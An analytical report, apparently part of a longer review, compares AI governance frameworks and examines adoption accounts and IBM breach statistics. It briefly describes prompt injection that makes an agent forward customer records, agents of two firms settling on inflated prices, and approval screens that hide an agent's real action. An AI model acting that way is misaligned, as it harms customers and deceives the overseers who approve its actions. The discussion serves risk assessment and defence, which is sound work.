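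*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist, one with over 1,700 risks and another with 314 types. Organising a comparison around one framework can favour that framework. For example, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, compared ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and Singapore's AI Verify under NIST's own four functions, which NIST's framework fits by definition.

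Crosswalks that merge items lose detail. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for AI in transport, combines 154 obligations into 12 controls, or about 13 per control. The obligations comprise 55 items from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 of the 72 subcategories in NIST's framework. The AI Act items come from the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 and an annex on documentation.

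Dhiman's crosswalk of the same three documents also includes the Act's articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Both crosswalks have eight domains, but the domains differ. Dhiman puts security in a domain with accuracy and robustness. In *UGAF-ITS*, the equivalent domain is called "Accuracy & Robustness", and no domain has security in its name. A team working only from those headings could give security very little attention.

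A match between a risk and a framework also doesn't show that a system is safe, because the match is the same however the system performs in tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose company carries out AI audits, match one risk, the leaking of personal data, to seven frameworks. They grade each match as exact, close or narrow, and Article 15 of the AI Act is a narrow one. They then cite published tests in which an early version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when given no example of a model doing so, 51% after one example and 84% after three.

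Crosswalk developers have answers to some of this. *UGAF-ITS* links every merged control to its original clauses, so an auditor can check or reverse a decision, and it keeps legal duties with no good match separate. Its results describe the structure of the combined controls, so they don't show that an organisation is ready to comply. No outsider has validated them.

Dhiman agrees that simple tables of matching clauses can mislead, but recommends linking each control to all three documents so that one piece of evidence can serve several purposes. That is the best use for a crosswalk. If the insurer has tested whether an outsider could alter its pricing model's training data, a crosswalk shows which clauses the test report helps to satisfy. A wrong match does little harm if somebody reads the clause before relying on it.

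Rankings need stronger evidence. A reviewer should publish the full list with the reason for each rating, and have at least two people rate the items separately. The 2025 study of the three governance documents is better than most in this respect. Close agreement between raters shows that they applied the same rules, but the rules or the arithmetic can still be wrong.

### Whether older frameworks leave agents uncovered

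A common complaint is that the broad frameworks were written too early for AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) correctly notes that officials finished the AI Act and NIST's framework before agents with lasting memory and access to tools were in wide use. But an old framework could fail to cover agents in three different ways: it might not mention them, not apply to them, or not explain how to control them.

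The broad frameworks apply to agents, though most don't discuss them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be protected against outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or use. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an email that makes an agent forward customers' records is plainly such an attempt, so the provider of a high-risk agent has to protect it against such emails.

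The criticism that these frameworks lack instructions is much stronger. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 don't specify where a system should check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe use of a tool, or what evidence an investigator needs to replay a disputed action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds no common model for controlling agents while they run.

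Both papers and the survey propose their own frameworks, which creates an incentive to emphasise the gap. The gap also isn't new, since NIST's framework leaves technical detail, such as how to configure a spam filter, to other documents. Missing detail matters more with agents because they can act on a mistake, for example by making a payment or deleting a file, before anyone sees it.

NIST's Generative AI Profile covers prompt injection under information security, but none of its twelve areas is about access to tools or autonomy, so a team would have to work out most of the agent-specific risks itself. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) overstates the profile's coverage by describing it as a reference for both generative and agentic AI that includes risks such as unverified tool access and escalation through autonomy.

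*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the most detailed numerical comparison, scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest at 65.3%, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored 48.7%.

These figures probably overstate coverage. The percentages seem to be average scores on a three-point scale divided by three, with one point given for no coverage. If so, a framework that covered nothing would get 33%. Rescaled so that no coverage counts as 0%, the figures would be about 48% for OWASP's project and 23% for NIST's framework. This would also explain how a framework that scored 65.3% could lack majority coverage in all nine categories, as Nguyen and colleagues report.

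The method of choosing threats put NIST at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model produce about 1,700 candidate threats and required it to explain how each one differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented. This makes sense for finding new threats, but a list that leaves out what NIST covers can't fairly measure NIST's coverage. One professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI carried out the initial expert review.

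Some of the threats still deserve attention. For example, an approval screen might show "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change the live database directly. A screen that showed only a summary could similarly mislead staff who approve the insurer's outgoing messages. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and identifies over-reliance on their output as a risk. This general duty would cover the threat, but an engineer still has to design a better screen.

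The frameworks have more trouble with agents whose use changes after purchase. Because the EU AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, a general office agent may not be high-risk when an insurer buys it. If the personnel department then uses it to rank job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the insurer can take on a provider's duties. The Act covers this change, but the insurer has to notice it.

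The other is harm from interactions between agents. The 2026 survey finds no liability framework for coordination failures among several agents. If the insurer's agent and a repair shop's agent settled on inflated prices, each company might be able to show that its own agent had followed its rules.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues found something similar when they mapped their own list to 18 frameworks. Only the frameworks written specifically for agents closely matched their category of agent risks. An organisation with agents should therefore add agent-specific guidance, such as the Singapore agency's addendum or OWASP's material, to whichever broad framework it uses.

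### Choosing a combination

The main need of a company that buys AI, such as the appliance company, is a security procedure. It could follow OWASP's five steps to find its systems, have each system's owner follow Singapore's four steps, and ask its model supplier for certificates and test results. NIST's Map function would help it consider harms that involve no attacker, such as the assistant misstating the returns policy. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would probably not be worth the expense unless a large client insisted on it. If the company operates in the EU, it should check each new use of AI against the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, because a tool for screening job applicants would give it duties as a deployer.

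A builder has to convince its customers that its product is secure and well managed. A software firm that sells a claims assistant to twenty insurers, for example, will get much the same questions from all of them, and it can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to answer some of those about management. It still needs ISO/IEC 27090 or the AI Exchange to guide the design, and its own attack tests as evidence of security. It should also state the assistant's intended purpose in its contracts, because a customer that used it to price health insurance would turn it into a high-risk system.

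For a firm subject to several sets of rules, Dhiman suggests using ISO/IEC 42001 as the management structure, NIST's functions as the method for assessing risk, and the AI Act as the legal minimum, with one register of controls and one store of evidence. This approach should reduce duplicate work, but Dhiman designed it for large companies that use cloud services and hasn't tested it in the field. It also lacks a detailed security procedure, so the insurer would have to add one.

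The insurer should also change the order. It can check its 91 uses of AI against the Act's list before it builds any management system, because the check mostly requires knowing what each use is for. The pricing model then has a deadline of December 2027. The claims assistant has no such deadline, but the insurer shouldn't put it off for that reason.

Dhiman recommends recording the legal, measured and organisational assessments of risk separately because they can differ. Before an engineer limited which policies the insurer's claims assistant could open, its inventory entry would have shown "not high-risk" in the legal column and 120,000 euros a year in the expected-loss column.

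## What organisations report after adopting a framework

Most public accounts of adopting these frameworks are either examples that governments write to teach a method or announcements by companies that have earned a certificate. They help with planning the work, but contain little evidence of whether it made anyone safer.

### A teaching example from Singapore

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's Companion Guide teaches its four steps partly through walkthroughs. *Securing AI Systems*, a set of slides by Loh (2025), presents one about a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Loh is the agency's lead consultant for AI security, so the slides are the publisher's explanation of its own method.

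The chatbot already has a model card, a short document describing a model, its data and its tests. According to the card, the data came from official websites, and the developers tested the chatbot with ordinary questions, problematic inputs and complex questions on its subject.

Loh says an organisation can use its existing risk procedures for every step except selecting and implementing controls. The guide offers 51 controls to choose from. The owner marks each one as yes, no or not applicable and notes how the chatbot implements it.

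| Control | What the owner recorded |
|---|---|
| Get data, models and software libraries from trusted sources | See the model card |
| Consider hardening the model | The system prompt sets limits on replies |
| Test the model before use | See the model card |
| Monitor inputs for attacks | A gateway detects and filters prompt injection |
| Have people verify outputs where viable | The system manager regularly checks the logs for odd replies |

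An appliance company could easily copy the form and fill it in for its support assistant in an afternoon, but the answers are weaker than they look. Two of them only point to the model card. The second answer relies on the system prompt, which an injected instruction may override. The check in the last answer catches a bad reply only after someone has read it. An assessor would want to know how many test attacks the developers tried and how many worked.

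The walkthrough is a teaching example, so it understandably doesn't report staff time or list what remained undone. Global Compliance News describes the guide's examples as showing how controls "may be applied". The UK government took a similar approach with its voluntary code, which Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains through scenarios and sample solutions.

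Singapore also consulted the public before publishing its AI security guidance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) reports 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations. The submissions were about drafts, so they are not evidence of how the finished guidance works in organisations that adopt it.

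### Companies working to ISO/IEC 42001

Intetics, a software company, gives the most specific account of getting certified. It already held certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). In its press release, Intetics (2026) says that preparation took four months, and that engineering, legal and compliance staff wrote 29 new policies and procedures and set up 10 registers, which are running records of risks and other matters. It does not say how many staff took part.

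The company hadn't expected the auditor to examine its technology in such depth. Its engineers had to explain the full design of an image-recognition system they had built for a client. Other companies can prepare by keeping engineers available during the audit. This close review of the design doesn't mean that the auditor also tested the system by attacking it.

Intetics produced a new policy or procedure roughly every three working days for four months. A competent team can write documents at that speed, but it takes longer to find out whether staff follow them. The release lists improvements, such as better tracing of where data comes from, but gives no figures and mentions no unfinished work.

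*TVS Sidekick* (2025) is an academic case study of TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company with an in-house AI assistant called Sidekick. The company already had formal management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management. It mapped the main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to these systems to decide where to concentrate. It also interviewed staff periodically about how well Sidekick worked for them.

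IBM's ISO 42001 certificate is limited in scope. It covers the management system for IBM's Granite language models, according to *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* by Gauthier, who works in product marketing at IBM, and Leist, who manages technical programmes there. A customer who buys a different AI product from IBM can't assume that the certificate covers it.

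### Studies of NIST's framework

No one certifies companies against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company that follows it has less reason to announce this publicly. Researchers have instead studied its adoption from outside the companies.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) argued that, a year after NIST released the framework, private companies were applying practices of the kind it recommends sporadically and selectively at best. The paper also warned that, at worst, a company could use the appearance of a trustworthy process to make harmful practices look legitimate. This assessment is nearly three years old, and many companies have started using AI since.

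*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) suggests one reason for the slow uptake: adoption may depend on conditions inside an organisation that the framework can't create. The study had language models play different roles at a consumer lender. In one version, the lender used a conventional model to estimate the risk of each loan. In the other, staff used an assistant built on a language model to help them assess applications.

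The lender can govern the conventional model largely as a single object because the model has scores, thresholds and recorded reasons for refusing a loan. With the assistant, harm can also come from how much staff rely on it, what they write down and how managers supervise them. The same is true at the insurer, where one team could manage the pricing model but the claims assistant's safety depends partly on the people who approve its messages.

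The distinction is convincing, but the method can't show what real employees would do. A language model playing a loan officer has no workload or manager, and those may be the main obstacles.

*Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), an exploratory study of how financial firms manage AI risk, found that they widely used human involvement and spread the work across distributed structures. That fits the lender's second case, but the study can't show how common the practice is or whether it reduced losses.

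### What the accounts have in common

The organisations mostly added AI to procedures they already had. TVS SCS UK reused its management systems, Intetics already held two related certificates, and Loh leaves three of the four steps to existing risk procedures. The appliance company may have nothing similar in place, so it should treat Intetics's four months as a low estimate.

It's unclear which step took longest, because even Intetics doesn't divide its four months between steps. Judging by the 29 policies and 10 registers, writing documents took a large share of that time. Neither Intetics nor Loh's walkthrough reports how often attacks succeeded before and after the new controls.

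The insurer could report such an outcome briefly, by stating how many of its 200 test emails succeeded before and after each change to its claims assistant. Readers could learn more from that than from a count of policies.

### Why readers mostly see successes

*Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (Isle of Man Today, 2026) reports that Dynascale, a technology group, earned its AI governance certificate together with ISO/IEC 27001 in a combined audit. The auditors found no non-conformances, meaning no places where the company fell short of the standards. Companies choose whether to publicise their results, and one with many non-conformances would be unlikely to do so.

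Being early also makes a certificate newsworthy. Dynascale is believed to be the first certified organisation on its island, and Snode (2026), a cyber defence company, says it is among the first in South Africa. Intetics claims to be among the first in the world, and IBM claims to be the first developer of open-source AI models to be certified. All four sell AI products or services, so they also have a reason to publicise their certificates to customers. A retailer that got certified to improve its own security would have less to gain from an announcement.

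Suppose 50 companies start working towards a certificate. Twenty give up because of the cost, 30 succeed, and 10 of those 30 publish an account. A reader who finds all the accounts will see ten successes and none of the 20 failures. The ten may also differ from the other successful companies, for example by having larger compliance teams, so their average time and cost may not be typical.

Accounts of failed attempts to adopt a framework would be particularly useful because they could show which step organisations fail at. But companies have good reasons not to publish them, since a list of unfinished controls helps attackers and could help a customer who sues after a leak.

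Independent reviewers reach different conclusions from the organisations themselves, as US government auditors did when they checked the tax agency's AI inventory. An announcement by the agency might have mentioned only how fast the inventory had grown.

### IBM's yearly survey of breaches

Surveys can include organisations that would never publish a case study. Security teams use IBM's yearly report on data breaches to justify their budgets, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. IBM sells the kind of security products that the findings favour.

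The 2026 edition of IBM's data breach report covers 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions, with 3,558 interviews about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations and the previous twelve months. Every organisation in both editions had suffered a breach, which IBM defines as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk.

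| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| No AI governance policy | 41% | 35% |
| Policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| Policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Had a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |

IBM combines the first two rows in its headline figure, so its 68% "without" a policy in 2026 includes organisations that were writing one. As Emerging Europe points out, the sample changes each year, so the table doesn't follow the same companies over time.

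IBM lists several limits in the 2025 edition. The sample isn't random, so margins of error don't apply, and IBM believes it leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. The study left out very small and very large breaches and didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did.

One question in the 2025 edition reads, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" In its press release, IBM (2025) says the fifth who answered yes had a breach "due to" shadow AI. But an incident can involve an unapproved chatbot without being caused by it.

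Two figures in IBM's 2025 report are hard to reconcile. It says that 63% of organisations had no AI governance policies, and later that 87% had no governance "policies or processes" to mitigate AI risk. Unless IBM put the questions to different groups, the second figure should be no higher than the first, because any organisation that lacks both policies and processes also lacks policies.

The figures on frameworks have a similar problem. Emerging Europe reports that between the two editions, use of AI governance frameworks fell from 39% to 33% and regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%, while adversarial testing rose from 22% to 25%. But the 2025 percentages count only the 37% of organisations that already had an AI policy, so the 39% using a framework were about 14% of the whole sample.

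Emerging Europe doesn't say whether the 2026 figures have the same base, so the trend is unclear. If the base is the same, the share of the whole sample using a framework fell from 14% to 11%. If the 2026 figures cover all 602 organisations, it rose from 14% to 33%.

### What the 97% can't show

In the 2025 edition, 97% of the organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. Only 13% of the 600 organisations had such a breach, so the figure represents about 76 of about 78 organisations. To know whether controls helped prevent breaches, we also need to know how common they were among the organisations that had no such breach.

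Suppose a study covers 1,000 companies that use AI, of which 100 had an AI-related breach. Of those 100, 97 lacked proper access controls, the same proportion as in IBM's report. The table shows two hypothetical cases for the other 900.

| | Group A: 97% of unbreached companies lacked controls | Group B: 50% of unbreached companies lacked controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unbreached companies without controls | 873 | 450 |
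| Unbreached companies with controls | 27 | 450 |
| Breach rate without controls | 97 of 970, or 10% | 97 of 547, or 18% |
| Breach rate with controls | 3 of 30, or 10% | 3 of 453, or 0.7% |

With group A, companies with controls were breached as often as companies without them. With group B, companies without controls were breached about 27 times as often. The 97% is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. If 99% of the unbreached companies had lacked controls, companies with controls would have had a higher breach rate, 25% against 10% for those without.

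American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes IBM's 2025 report as saying that AI systems without governance "are more likely to be breached". The report covers only organisations that had a breach, so it has no unbreached comparison group to support that claim.

The 2026 edition allows a partial comparison, because it also reports that only 40% of all 602 organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, so about 361 did not. Of the roughly 126 organisations that had an AI incident, 116 (92%) lacked proper controls. That would leave about 245 of the other 476, or roughly half, without controls. The gap between 92% and half looks more like group B than group A.

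But this calculation treats two differently worded findings as if they meant the same thing. An organisation whose staff all share one password for an AI system has an access control, but not a proper one. Someone explaining a breach is also more likely to call the controls inadequate in hindsight. The 476 had all suffered some other kind of breach, so the comparison leaves out companies that avoided breaches.

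Even a clean comparison with group B wouldn't prove that the controls caused the difference, because companies that restrict access to their AI probably also patch their servers and train their staff. The controls may also not address the attacks these organisations face. In the 2025 edition, 21% of the organisations with an AI incident reported evasion, which can require only an ordinary login, as when a customer submits a doctored photograph to fool a repair-cost model.

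A better study would record the controls of companies that use AI, then count their breaches over the following year. Suppose 10% of companies without controls and 5% of companies with them have an AI-related breach in that year. A study with about 430 companies in each group, or around 860 in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That isn't far above the 600 or so companies that IBM studies each year. The researchers would still need to compare companies of similar size and security budget.

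In IBM's 2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report, organisations with AI governance policies had breaches that cost about 147,000 dollars (roughly 3%) less than average. IBM analysed each factor in isolation, so the difference could come from something else those organisations did.

### Buyers, auditors and insurers

People who work with these frameworks can reply that the frameworks are meant to do more than prevent attacks. A buyer can't inspect every supplier's AI, but a certificate lets an independent auditor do some of the checking. Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained* says that large buyers are adding questions about AI governance to their tenders, and that a certificate reduces ambiguity without answering every technical question. Snowflake promotes its data platform as a way to organise the evidence for certification, so it benefits if more companies seek certificates.

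The argument is fair, and it makes success easier to measure. Suppose a software firm spends two days on each of the 30 security questionnaires it answers a year, and a certificate halves the work. It saves 30 days a year, or 90 over the three years a certificate typically lasts. If three people spent half their time on the preparation for four months, it would take about 125 days, not counting the yearly audits. The firm would lose time overall, but a single contract it would otherwise have missed could easily pay for the difference.

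A shared framework also gives auditors an agreed list to check against, and the company's Statement of Applicability saves them from reconstructing every decision through interviews.

Cyber insurers could also use a framework to ask every applicant the same questions. Whether following one should lower a company's premium depends on a comparison that IBM's study lacks, between companies that had a breach and companies that didn't. Insurers are well placed to make this comparison because their customers include both. If they recorded each customer's controls when the policy began, they could compare the claims a few years later.
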